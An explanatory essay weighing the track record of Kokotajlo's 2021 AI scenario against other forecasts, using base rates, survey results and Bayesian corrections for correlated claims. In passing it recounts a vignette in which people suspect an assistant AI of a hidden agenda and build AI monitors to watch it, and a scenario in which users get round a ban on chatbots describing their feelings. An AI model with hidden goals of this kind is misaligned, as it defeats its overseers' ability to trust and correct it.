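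There is no published count of the vignettes. AI Impacts reported two small workshops in 2021 and the same two in August 2022. It says that its public collection, *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021), contains only some of the results. The collection also includes mainstream entertainment, and many of its entries are incomplete. Two small workshops probably produced a few dozen vignettes at most, so 30 is a reasonable but rough guess for the size of this group.

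### What the other vignettes said

Nobody appears to have graded any of the other vignettes against what happened. The collection's ratings measure how strongly AI Impacts recommends a piece to people thinking about the future of AI, based on a rough mixture of realism, useful intuitions and ease of reading.

In a vignette by Katja Grace, a device called Pepi arrives in 2025, the only date in the story. It is a disk the size of a hockey puck that listens to and watches everything around its owner and makes useful suggestions, such as which omelette to order. Almost everyone gets one, and new versions come out every three months. Pepi will send emails, make bookings and transfer money if asked. People come to suspect that Pepi has its own agenda, so they build thousands of separately trained AIs, the Peeperi, to watch Pepi and each other.

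The date is wrong, because no such device took off in 2025, but much of the rest looks accurate. Pepi first learns to predict what a person would say, and then gets further training to say things people are glad to hear, which is roughly how companies train chatbots now. AI agents do send emails and make bookings, and developers do use AI to monitor AI, although today's monitors fall far short of the Peeperi, who know at least as much about the mind they are watching as that mind does. Someone who quoted only the accurate passages could make Grace look prescient too. Selection effects can therefore apply to passages within a scenario as well as to whole scenarios.

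The other vignettes are harder to grade. *The Language of Bird*, from the June workshop, is a fictional talk at a 2028 conference for Python programmers, but its author says it isn't a likely future. It describes what might happen if the author's research went far better than expected while most other AI research stalled.

A reader of AI Impacts' announcement on LessWrong posted another vignette in the comments. In it, AI learns to generate convincing ideologies on demand, neighbours fight small civil wars, people who parrot the party line replace researchers, and society eventually loses the technology. The vignette gives no dates, and its main theme is AI propaganda, which is also the subject of one of the least accurate predictions in Kokotajlo's story. That is some evidence that people in this circle made the same mistakes, and that their scenarios were therefore not independent.

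Most of the other AI stories from that year have no dates either. Kokotajlo liked the ones by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, but complained that they had no dates, durations or numbers. For example, Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* gives no date for when AI starts running factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, or designing the robots that work in them.

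By late September 2021 another writer had posted a story that Kokotajlo welcomed as exactly what he had hoped to inspire. In the story, Google announces a model that can build simple business software from a plain description, AI-written articles and AI-made videos crowd out most human creators, and eventually the world ends. Kokotajlo first asked for dates. The writer replied that they had left them out deliberately, partly because they didn't know enough to have a strong view on timing. The software prediction was a good one. A reader pointed out at the time that the best coding model could write only one function at a time, and AI can now build whole applications. But because the story has no dates, its timing can't be checked, and a grader could have given it credit for that prediction in any year from 2022 to 2040.

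Even if the workshops produced dozens of vignettes, very few scenarios may have been comparable to Kokotajlo's, which gave dates and quantities for each year. Counting only scenarios with that detail, the sample might be one or two.

### Other candidates

Counting only a narrow set of earlier scenarios is too generous to Kokotajlo, because people would also have quoted a book or a report if it had turned out right. A wider count would include *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, which opens with the story of a secret team whose AI, Prometheus, designs better versions of itself. It earns money from online piecework, moves into entertainment and ends up controlling much of the world's media and politics. Readers can check the order of events, but Tegmark gives no dates.

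*AI 2041*, by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, and the novelist Chen Qiufan, came out in September 2021. It contains ten stories set in different parts of the world around 2041, each with an essay by Lee on the technology involved. One story deals with deepfakes in Nigeria and another with AI tutors for Korean orphans. Both technologies already exist, but 2041 is still 15 years away. Nobody appears to have graded either book systematically.

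Some evidence suggests that hindsight alone did not single out the 2021 story. It went online on 6 August 2021. The Alignment Newsletter linked to it a week later, and the Forecasting Newsletter did so in its August issue and again in January 2022, when it looked back at 2021. Readers who follow forecasting had thus picked it out before anyone could have graded much of it, so the relevant comparison may be with the few scenarios that got similar attention at the time.

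On the other hand, in a later comment on *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo wrote that many readers who expected the big changes from AI to be more than 20 years away had found the story roughly right. He thought they hadn't noticed how close his 2026 was to takeover. If he was right about those readers, many well-informed people in 2021 would have written something similar about the first few years, and p for such people was probably well above 3%.

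### Graded futurists

Few people have checked old predictions in bulk, but those who have give a rough idea of how accurate such predictions usually are. Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine* responds to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future and warned against looking only at those who became famous for being right. Karnofsky therefore chose Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction. He says he vaguely remembered that people talk about a "Big Three" of science fiction and looked up who they were.

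Arb Research collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them for predictions, which contractors then scored. Arb offered readers $5 for each cell in the results that they could show was wrong. Karnofsky ignored the few predictions that looked less than 30 years ahead.

Asimov got about half of his predictions right, including some hard ones, such as his 1964 prediction that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Clarke had a similar hit rate, but Karnofsky found his correct predictions less impressive. Heinlein got about 35% right, and some of those were nearly worthless, such as the prediction that there would be no time travel. He also correctly predicted that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, but elsewhere he predicted that medicine would conquer it, so an admirer could quote only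 the correct prediction.

Karnofsky thinks this record is fine for people making casual guesses, and that forecasts about advanced AI deserve more trust because more work went into them. He also mentions two studies that found other futurists were 76% and 37% accurate overall, but he had read only the abstracts and thought the figures were hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

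The programmer Dan Luu was much less impressed by futurists. To avoid selecting for success, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and kept those whose predictions were old enough to check. All of them did badly. Besides Kurzweil's 7%, he gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon, the best of the group, 10%. None of the few Buckminster Fuller predictions he could check was correct. Others, including Alvin Toffler, made predictions that were mostly too vague to score. Luu writes that Toffler tended to declare a trend important just as it was about to stop.

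Because none of these people was accurate, Luu added others he remembered as having done better. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50% for accuracy, and the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. Luu acknowledges that choosing people this way introduces bias, so this half of his study has the same selection problem as the praise for Kokotajlo.

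The accurate predictors in Luu's study knew their subject in depth and had a record of learning from past errors. The inaccurate ones knew each subject only superficially and applied one or two big ideas to everything, such as that progress is exponential. Kurzweil also rounded numbers in his own favour. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and concluded that within ten years the gain would exceed a year per year. The real figures were about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Luu wrote most of his review before reading other people's work on forecasting, and afterwards found that he mostly agreed with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied unusually accurate forecasters.

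Kokotajlo has at least some of the good habits. He was researching AI full time when he wrote the story, and he has publicly reviewed his misses. But he also relied on one big idea, that scaling would continue, which is one of the bad habits Luu lists. Another is picking out a few successful predictions to promote the next set. *AI 2027* comes fairly close to this when it cites the 2021 story.

These hit rates can replace the made-up 3% in the formula. Spicer graded 19 of Kokotajlo's 35 claims as fully right. If the claims were independent, a writer with Heinlein's 35% chance of getting each one right would do at least that well about 1.5% of the time. A writer with Asimov's 50% would do so about 37% of the time, and one with Dixon's 10% almost never. Among 46 writers with Heinlein's rate, there would be about an even chance that at least one matched Kokotajlo. With Asimov's rate, two writers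 would be enough for a 60% chance.

These figures are very rough. Asimov was looking decades ahead, and he would presumably have got more than half his claims right if he had predicted only the next three years, which would make Kokotajlo's score less unusual. The claims in a story also depend on each other, so very good and very bad scores are more common than this calculation allows. A hit rate like Kokotajlo's was therefore probably fairly ordinary for a thoughtful writer who knew the field, and it can be explained without assuming a large pool of forgotten scenarios. Any stronger case for his foresight has to rest on which claims he got right.

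### Kokotajlo's challenge to his critics

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo invited later critics to produce a rival story from 2021 that was more accurate than his and about as detailed, so that its author had taken a similar risk of being wrong. If anyone managed that, he wrote, "I bow deeply in respect!"

Nobody appears to have responded to the post with a similar scenario before ChatGPT came out. Much of the discussion under the post is a long argument about whether machines could take the planet Mercury apart fast enough to surround the sun with solar collectors, which wouldn't happen until after the published story ends. Later posts that link to the story include some similar scenarios, such as "The next decades might be wild" (December 2022) and "What 2025 looks like" (May 2023), but by then it was no longer difficult to predict that chatbots would catch on.

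The challenge is a fair answer to people who only list his mistakes. Anyone who wrote in detail about the 2020s in 2021 would have got many things wrong, so a list of errors shows poor judgement only if someone else did better. The selection objection is also weaker if he really wrote the only detailed, dated AI scenario of that year, because there were few other chances for a lucky success.

But the terms of the challenge exclude most of the people who might have beaten him. Someone who thought AI would change little by 2026 had no reason to write a five-year story about it. A forecaster who gave good probabilities for separate events in 2021 wouldn't qualify, because a list of probabilities isn't a scenario. Even the State of AI Report wouldn't qualify, because it forecasts one year ahead, which is much easier than writing five years of history in one go.

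## The argument that past hits show the method works

In his challenge, Kokotajlo assumes that writing a detailed story is a sensible way to forecast. Many people who cite his record go further and argue that the hits show his method works, so a later scenario written with the same method, such as *AI 2027*, deserves more trust than its arguments alone would justify.

### Writing one year at a time

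A scenario writer treats the story's earlier years as if they had happened, guesses included, when writing the next one. Statisticians call this conditioning. "What will happen in 2024?" becomes "What will happen in 2024 if 2022 and 2023 went like this?", which is narrower and often easier to answer. At each step the writer has to ask, as Kokotajlo put it in *What 2026 looks like*, "but actually though, what would really happen in this situation?" He found the question humbling. Several times a passage seemed implausible to him, but he couldn't think of anything better and moved on.

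The last step is to revise the scenario in response to criticism. Kokotajlo published the years up to 2026 partly to get comments that would help him write 2027. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes a more systematic version that Lifland and others tried in 2024. Each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to artificial superintelligence, then discussed and revised it in a group of three. Readers assumed that someone else's scenario had come true up to a given stage and estimated the median year for superintelligence. If a reader and a writer agree on the year once stage four has happened, but not when only stage two has, they disagree about how likely the steps in between are.

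Nearly all of the 23 people who gave feedback thought the workshop was worth their time, and they generally got more out of the writing than the discussion. Their approval is no evidence that the method makes forecasts more accurate. But six of them let the organisers publish their scenarios, so anyone could now check those against more than two and a half years of events.

### Questions nobody had asked

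Users of the method think it helps them notice things they would miss by working through a list of forecasting questions. Kokotajlo's example is the part of the 2021 story about how chatbots would learn to talk about their own feelings.

In his scenario, hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots by 2026. Some of them would ask a chatbot what it was like to be one, so he had to decide what it would answer. He reasoned that people would be disappointed by a chatbot that didn't know what it was, so training would teach chatbots about themselves. Inconsistent answers would embarrass the companies, and that would push each chatbot towards a consistent account. Flat denials would bore people, so the account that won out would be that chatbots found some things painful and others pleasant. If a company forbade this, users would get around the ban, for example by asking about "anticipation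 of negative reward" instead of pain.

Kokotajlo told Asterisk that he only thought to ask the question because he had written the story up to that point. This is probably the best argument for scenarios, because nobody can put a probability on a question that nobody has thought of. But it supports scenarios as a way to find questions, and his answer to this one was only partly right. Companies did start with flat denials and then move away from them, but in different directions. Anthropic wrote a constitution to shape Claude's character, while OpenAI, in Kokotajlo's description, treats ChatGPT more as a tool.

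The same method also produced the worst part of the story. In 2021 Kokotajlo thought that many technology companies were openly on the left and were using moderation to influence public debate. He supposed that they would soon do this more effectively with AI, and that conservatives would respond by building their own internet services. Since good propaganda models would be expensive, he expected a few large blocs to end up with most of the users. Each step follows about as naturally as the steps about chatbots' feelings. But the companies became less keen on steering debate, and some of them switched sides and supported Donald Trump, which removed the basis for the later steps. When each year of a scenario is conditioned on earlier ones, a mistake in an early year carries over into every later year that depends on it.

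The method is also hard to separate from the person who used it, since nobody seems to have graded the other vignettes from the 2021 workshop. If Kokotajlo's story was accurate because he knew a lot about language models, a less knowledgeable writer who follows the same steps shouldn't expect the same results.

### The argument as a Bayesian update

Readers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the hits should change their minds. The rule is simplest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

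Suppose that in 2021 a reader gave a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) that Kokotajlo's method beats the guesses of an informed peer, someone who knew the field about as well but didn't write scenarios. Suppose also that each hit multiplies the odds by 1.3 and each miss by 0.7. These inputs are only illustrative. Excluding partial marks, Spicer's grades in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* come to 19 hits and 7 misses. If the claims are independent, the hits multiply the odds by 1.3^19, or about 146, and the misses by 0.7^7, or about 0.082. The combined factor of about 12 raises the odds from 0.25 to about 3, and the probability from 20% to about 75%.

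That looks like strong support, but the two factors contain an assumption about the peer. They fit together only if the peer gets 50% of such claims right and the method gets 65% right, since 0.65/0.50 is 1.3 and 0.35/0.50 is 0.7. This table keeps the method 15 percentage points ahead and changes the peer's hit rate:

| Peer's hit rate | Method's hit rate | Factor for a hit | Factor for a miss | Probability after 19 hits and 7 misses |
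| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 55% | 1.38 | 0.75 | 93% |
| 50% | 65% | 1.30 | 0.70 | 75% |
| 60% | 75% | 1.25 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 70% | 85% | 1.21 | 0.50 | 7% |

In the last row, the record counts against the method. Kokotajlo got 73% of these claims right, close to the 70% expected of a peer and well below 85%.

Other choices matter less, or their effects are more obvious. With the original factors, a reader who started at 5% would end at 39%, and one who started at 50% would end at 92%. Counting each of the nine partial marks as half a hit and half a miss would lower the 75% to 66%. The calculation also treats every claim as a separate test, which overstates the evidence if many of the hits depended on the same assumption about scaling.

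So it matters how many of these claims an informed peer would have got right in 2021. Judging by Spicer's difficulty marks, a peer would probably have got more than half right, because most of the hits were not very hard to foresee.

### Foresight, or watching the right things

In a comment on the 2021 story, Thane Ruthenis (2025) asked Kokotajlo whether he had made unusually good predictions, or had paid attention to the right things when hardly anyone else did and then made fairly basic extrapolations. Ruthenis was trying to work out how far to trust *AI 2027*, which seemed ordinary. The older story seemed surprisingly prescient, partly because it had foreseen the weaknesses of language models as well as their strengths. But Ruthenis had barely known how deep learning worked in 2021, and wondered whether someone immersed in the field then would have found the first story just as ordinary.

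Kokotajlo remembered that the story had seemed less wild to insiders than to everyone else, and people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him it seemed about right. He guessed that two thirds of the reason *AI 2027* looked tamer was what Ruthenis had learned since 2021. The other third was that *AI 2027* really was more cautious, because it had several authors, more scrutiny and less space, and they had cut many of the subplots. He didn't see much of a distinction on the main question. In his experience, the best way to make unusually good predictions was to pay attention to the right things early and then extrapolate, and he asked how else one would do it.

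That seems right as an account of good forecasting, but it doesn't settle Ruthenis's question of whether the edge would last. If Kokotajlo did well in 2021 because few people were watching language models, his advantage should have shrunk now that so many are. His memory of the insiders' reaction also suggests that the relevant peers would have done well on many of his claims, which points towards the lower rows of the table. He may be misremembering, and friends tend to be polite about a long post, but he had no obvious motive to make his own story sound less original.

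A 2025 forecasting survey gives some idea of how large the edge is today. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people around the end of 2024 to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, analysed the answers of all 421 forecasters. Most had some experience in AI but not much, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts compare with the outcomes as follows:

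| What they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine learning engineering (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
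| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on SWE-bench. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. Part of that error came from the organisers, who gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

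The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff, Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo, ranked 10th, 16th and 41st of 413 forecasters. Staff could choose whether to share their names, so these ranks may overstate the group's performance a little, but all three still did better than nine in ten of the other forecasters. Each did worst on a question where he expected faster progress than happened, which was SWE-bench for Vollmer and RE-Bench for the other two.

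Kokotajlo's team probably still forecasts better than other people who follow AI closely, but its advantage on one-year questions looks modest. The survey is a better test of the people than of the scenario method, since participants didn't have to write a scenario.

### Bold forecasters against cautious ones

Supporters also make a broader argument about types of forecaster. Collier, a moderate by temperament, saw someone on Twitter remark that the crazy bullish futurists had a better record on AI than the sensible moderates, and it made her nervous because she thought it was true. Kokotajlo agreed, and said that in the decade or more he had followed the field, "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked." One of his examples was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who predicted in the 2000s that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. That forecast can't count for much as evidence because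 it isn't due yet.

Forecasts that both sides registered in advance are a fairer test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which finished a month before ChatGPT came out. According to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 169 people took part. Some were experts in areas such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters, who have unusually good records on general forecasting questions. Over several months they worked through four stages, earning rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more worried, especially about AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's views.

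By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
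| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts, who made the bolder forecasts, did better than the superforecasters on AI, although even they had thought most of these outcomes unlikely. They did worse on climate technology. Experts expected plants to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

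Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The institute points out that the rules had an advantage, because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, the result weakens the case for crediting Kokotajlo's hits on computing power and model size to the scenario method, since he was extending a trend in those forecasts and simple extrapolation is hard to beat.

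The clearest case of a cautious forecast failing is a bet from the same year. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of seven things would happen by the start of 2026. The list included a score above 90% on MATH, an Olympiad gold medal and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, both at least two years before the deadline. Barnett later wrote that anyone familiar with the benchmarks could have noticed how poor the predictions were. The outcome showed that AI was improving quickly on tests, but it did not address the argument Barnett had made all along, that there was a huge gap between doing well on tests and reshaping the economy.

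Forecasters were still underestimating time horizons this year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median predictions of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters for the longest task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

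Ajeya Cotra is harder to classify. She finished third in the AI Digest survey, but wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and greatly underestimated revenue. She had predicted $17 billion, against $30.5 billion in the survey's results at the time. In January 2026 she picked five kinds of task, including playing video games, organising events and mathematics. For each, she named an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. People she respects told her she was probably somewhat too bullish.

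In August Cotra scored the list in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models. Of the easier tasks, AI had clearly done two, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel. It was close to making a coherent four-minute video, and she couldn't tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, AI had not managed a wedding for 100 guests, a festival-quality film, a very good long text game or expert play at a new strategy game. She thought it had beaten the fifth, a publishable paper in mathematics or theoretical computer science, at least in spirit, though some people doubted that AI could explain its results well enough. (AI has since proved far more important theorems, so she was right to count it.)

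That makes about four tasks out of ten. Cotra's probabilities implied five by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August at a steady rate. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and she chose them partly because they were easy to specify, which she says also makes them easier for AI.

### Bold forecasts that failed

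Collier and Kokotajlo compared the moderates with the futurists who turned out well. Luu's futurists were bold too, and most of them did badly. Kokotajlo acknowledges that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and some others at OpenAI and Anthropic were too bullish about AGI arriving by now. By the AI Futures Project's own measurements, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. AI Digest's forecasters underestimated revenue, but Aschenbrenner overestimated it. According to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), he had sketched annualized revenue of around $100 billion, while the most generous estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion.

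Some cautious forecasters have also done well. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel at the start of 2018, and has graded them every year since. People thought he was being very pessimistic, but Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the predictions held up pretty well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. He correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and would build on an already published paper, but he did not foresee that it would be language models. He graded these predictions himself, as Kokotajlo did with Collier.

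Brooks could skip topics he didn't understand, an advantage that a scenario writer gives up. He nearly included a prediction that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies. Kokotajlo couldn't easily leave politics out of a story about the next five years, though he has less expertise there than in AI.

The most useful warning comes from a group of experts with an excellent early record. In 2016 Katja Grace, who later organised the vignettes workshop with Kokotajlo, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, found that six had come later than the median forecast and six earlier. The researchers correctly forecast that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023. But they had also expected AI to be folding laundry and beating the best Angry Birds players by about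 2021, and it was doing neither.

When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, nearly all the respondents were new, but she chose them in the same way and asked the same questions. This time nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none came later. Respondents thought AI would win at top-level poker in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019. Alexander suspects that in both years many respondents named a number of years that sounded about right for how hard the task seemed. Those estimates happened to match the pace of progress in 2016 but were far too long by 2022.

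Someone who graded the first survey in 2022 could easily have concluded that expert surveys work, trusted the second one, and been badly wrong. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Kokotajlo, who reasons far more explicitly than someone filling in a questionnaire, but it shows that a run of accurate dates can come from habits that happen to suit the period.

On this evidence, bold forecasters have been more accurate than cautious ones since about 2020 on what AI software can do, and the cautious ones have often predicted much slower progress than occurred. Bold forecasters have no similar advantage in general. Even on AI, the forecasters in the AI Digest survey who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse on their 2025 forecasts than those who expected them later, though the difference could easily be chance.

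### How far Kokotajlo thinks readers should update

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to find out whose long-run views deserve trust. It divided the 2022 participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100, but the correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. This is a weak test because only 38 questions had been settled. Even so, the tournament gives no support for treating good short-run forecasters as a guide to the danger from AI.

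Kokotajlo has said his record should count for somewhere between zero and infinity. By his account, *AI 2027* was arguably an easier forecast than the 2021 story because it didn't look as far ahead, but it was harder because it covered more technological change. He thinks the 2021 story covered the steps from models that predict text to models that generate it, then to models that reason in text before answering, and then to agents. *AI 2027* has more steps to cover, including large organisations of AI agents, models that keep learning as they work, completely new designs and the intelligence explosion.

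Collier replied that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Kokotajlo thinks people overuse that phrase. He accepts that an improbable claim needs more evidence, and that each layer of speculation makes a story less likely, but says people are often wrong about which claims are improbable. His example is economists who rule out growth above 10% a year because it has never happened. By the same reasoning, he says, economists two hundred years ago would have ruled out everything since. Collier answered that at almost any moment in history, you would have been right to predict that you weren't about to live through the Industrial Revolution. Both points are fair, and Kokotajlo's record on chatbots doesn't help much to decide between them, because they disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion was before taking that record into account.

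He suggested that readers compare how crazy the 2021 story would have seemed to them in 2021 with how crazy *AI 2027* seems now. The result depends heavily on the reader, since Ruthenis found *AI 2027* ordinary and Collier found parts of it implausible. Kokotajlo had already made the comparison in his reply to Ruthenis. *AI 2027* felt more speculative to him than the 2021 story had when he wrote it, because it describes about two years of fairly normal progress and then an intelligence explosion. He wrote that it would be a huge achievement if *AI 2027* looked as accurate in 2029 as the 2021 story did in 2025.

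## The objection that one bet on scaling explains the hits

Many of Kokotajlo's correct claims may follow from one bet he made in 2021, that scaling would keep producing more capable models. Anyone who made that bet would also have expected bigger models, higher training costs and more users, and would have been right about several things at once. If scaling had stopped working in 2022, many of those predictions would have failed together. The 19 claims that Spicer marked fully right might therefore reflect only a few good judgements, or even one.

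*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a study that estimates how likely AI systems are to be conscious, uses newspapers to illustrate how much evidence a second source adds. A second copy of the same newspaper gives you no new reason to believe a story. A different newspaper that took the story from the same wire report gives you a little more reason, but less than one that sent its own reporter. Kokotajlo's claims about model size and training cost are like the two newspapers that relied on the same wire report.

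### How many tests 35 claims amount to

The usual correction starts from r, the average correlation between pairs of claims. It is 0 if the success of one claim has nothing to do with the success of another, and 1 if they all come true or fail together. The effective number of independent claims is the number of separate tests that n linked claims amount to:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For Spicer's 35 claims, an r of 0.1 gives 35/4.4, or about 8. An r of 0.3 gives 35/11.2, or about 3.

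The formula comes from research on expert advice. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent advisers provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If n advisers make independent errors with variance v, the average of their estimates has error variance v/n. If their errors instead have correlation r, the variance rises to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting that equal to v/m and solving for m gives the number of independent advisers who would do equally well.

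The loss can be large. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at Time magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell, all using the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.6, which makes the 13 of them worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. (That is probably too harsh, because forecasts can also agree by being right, and the formula is about shared errors.)

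The formula also limits the effective number of tests to 1/r. If r is 0.1, no list of claims can amount to more than 10 tests. A grader who found 100 claims in Kokotajlo's story would have about 9 tests instead of 8.

Nobody has measured r for these claims, and a single run of history isn't enough to estimate it. But a fairly modest dependence on one shared premise is enough to produce the values above. Suppose scaling had an even chance of continuing, and each claim had a 66% chance of coming true if it continued and a 34% chance if it didn't. If the claims had nothing else in common, r would be about 0.1. With chances of 77% and 23%, it would be about 0.3.

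### The corrected Bayesian example

The Bayesian example with 19 hits and 7 misses raised a reader's confidence in the scenario method from 20% to 75%, but only because it counted every claim as a separate test. To correct for this, the reader can take the natural log of the combined factor of 12, shrink it in proportion to the effective number of claims, and convert it back. If r is 0.1, the claims count for 8/35 as much as independent claims would, so the log shrinks from about 2.49 to 0.57 and the factor falls from 12 to 1.76. The reader's odds then rise from 0.25 to 0.44, a probability of 31%.

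| Average correlation (r) | Effective number of claims | Combined factor | Probability, starting from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 35 | 12 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 13 | 2.5 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1.25 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.15 | 22% |

Even a small departure from independence removes most of the support. A reader who thinks r is at least 0.1 should become only slightly more confident, even under the original assumption that an informed peer gets half of such claims right.

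Shrinking the log is the same as raising the factor to a fractional power. Statisticians do this with whole datasets, and *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015) explains that it has roughly the same effect as using a smaller sample. *Bayesian Inference from Composite Likelihoods, with an Application to Spatial Extremes* (2009) describes a similar adjustment for models that treat linked events as independent. With enough data, the estimates from such models are about right, but the uncertainty the models give for them can be badly wrong.

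The correction is only an approximation when applied to Kokotajlo's record. One could argue that n should be 26, since the partial marks were not used in the calculation, and that would give 34% and 25% instead of 31% and 24%. The correction also weakens evidence against the method. If informed peers get 70% of these claims right and the method should get 85%, the same record lowers the reader's confidence from 20% to 7% without the correction, but only to 16% with an r of 0.1. Anyone who discounts Kokotajlo's hits because of the scaling objection therefore has to discount his misses as well.

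A bigger problem is that the formula uses an average, and Kokotajlo's claims probably come in clumps. Suppose 12 of the 35 were in effect the same claim and the other 23 were independent. The average r would be 0.11, and the formula would give about 7 tests. But a grader who noticed the repetition could count the 12 claims once and keep 24 tests. It is therefore worth looking at what each claim assumes.

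### Sorting the claims by premise

Some of the best-known claims in *What 2026 looks like* need little besides the scaling bet, and others need a further premise that could easily have been wrong:

| Claim | What it needs besides the scaling bet | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The biggest models have half a trillion parameters in 2023 and trillions by 2025 | Companies willing to pay | Roughly right |
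| A top model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train in 2023 | Companies willing to pay | Roughly right |
| People pay for chatbots | People enjoy talking to a model trained for conversation | Right |
| Models write notes to themselves before answering | Training can keep a long series of notes on track | Right |
| Several model calls cooperate on a task | The calls can pass work between them reliably | Right |
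| Safety researchers contrive tests for treachery, with confusing results | The researchers get access, and AI behaviour varies a lot with the setup | Right |
| AI agents come from training on games such as Diplomacy | Games are the best training ground | Wrong, though the agents arrived |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | Companies finish new chip factories quickly | Wrong |
| The internet splits into ideological territories | Technology companies keep taking sides in politics | Probably wrong |

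The claims about size and cost are the clearest case of double-counting. Training a bigger model on more data takes more chips for longer, so the cost rises almost automatically.

Predicting paid chatbots takes one more step than betting on scaling, because people don't automatically want to talk to a powerful text predictor. But that step was small in 2021. The day after posting the story, Kokotajlo added a note that the Chinese chatbot market was already worth $420 million a year and had 10 million active users. So he was predicting growth in an existing business, which better models would obviously help.

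The claim about notes to self is more impressive. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, and Kokotajlo compared one such step to "an intuitive reaction, a snap judgment". But a model that writes down intermediate steps can read them back and build on them. In his scenario, developers try this in 2024, but the models get distracted and end up producing gibberish. By 2025, developers have made it work well enough that running models for longer matters more than making them bigger. This technique, usually called chain of thought or reasoning, is now standard in strong models.

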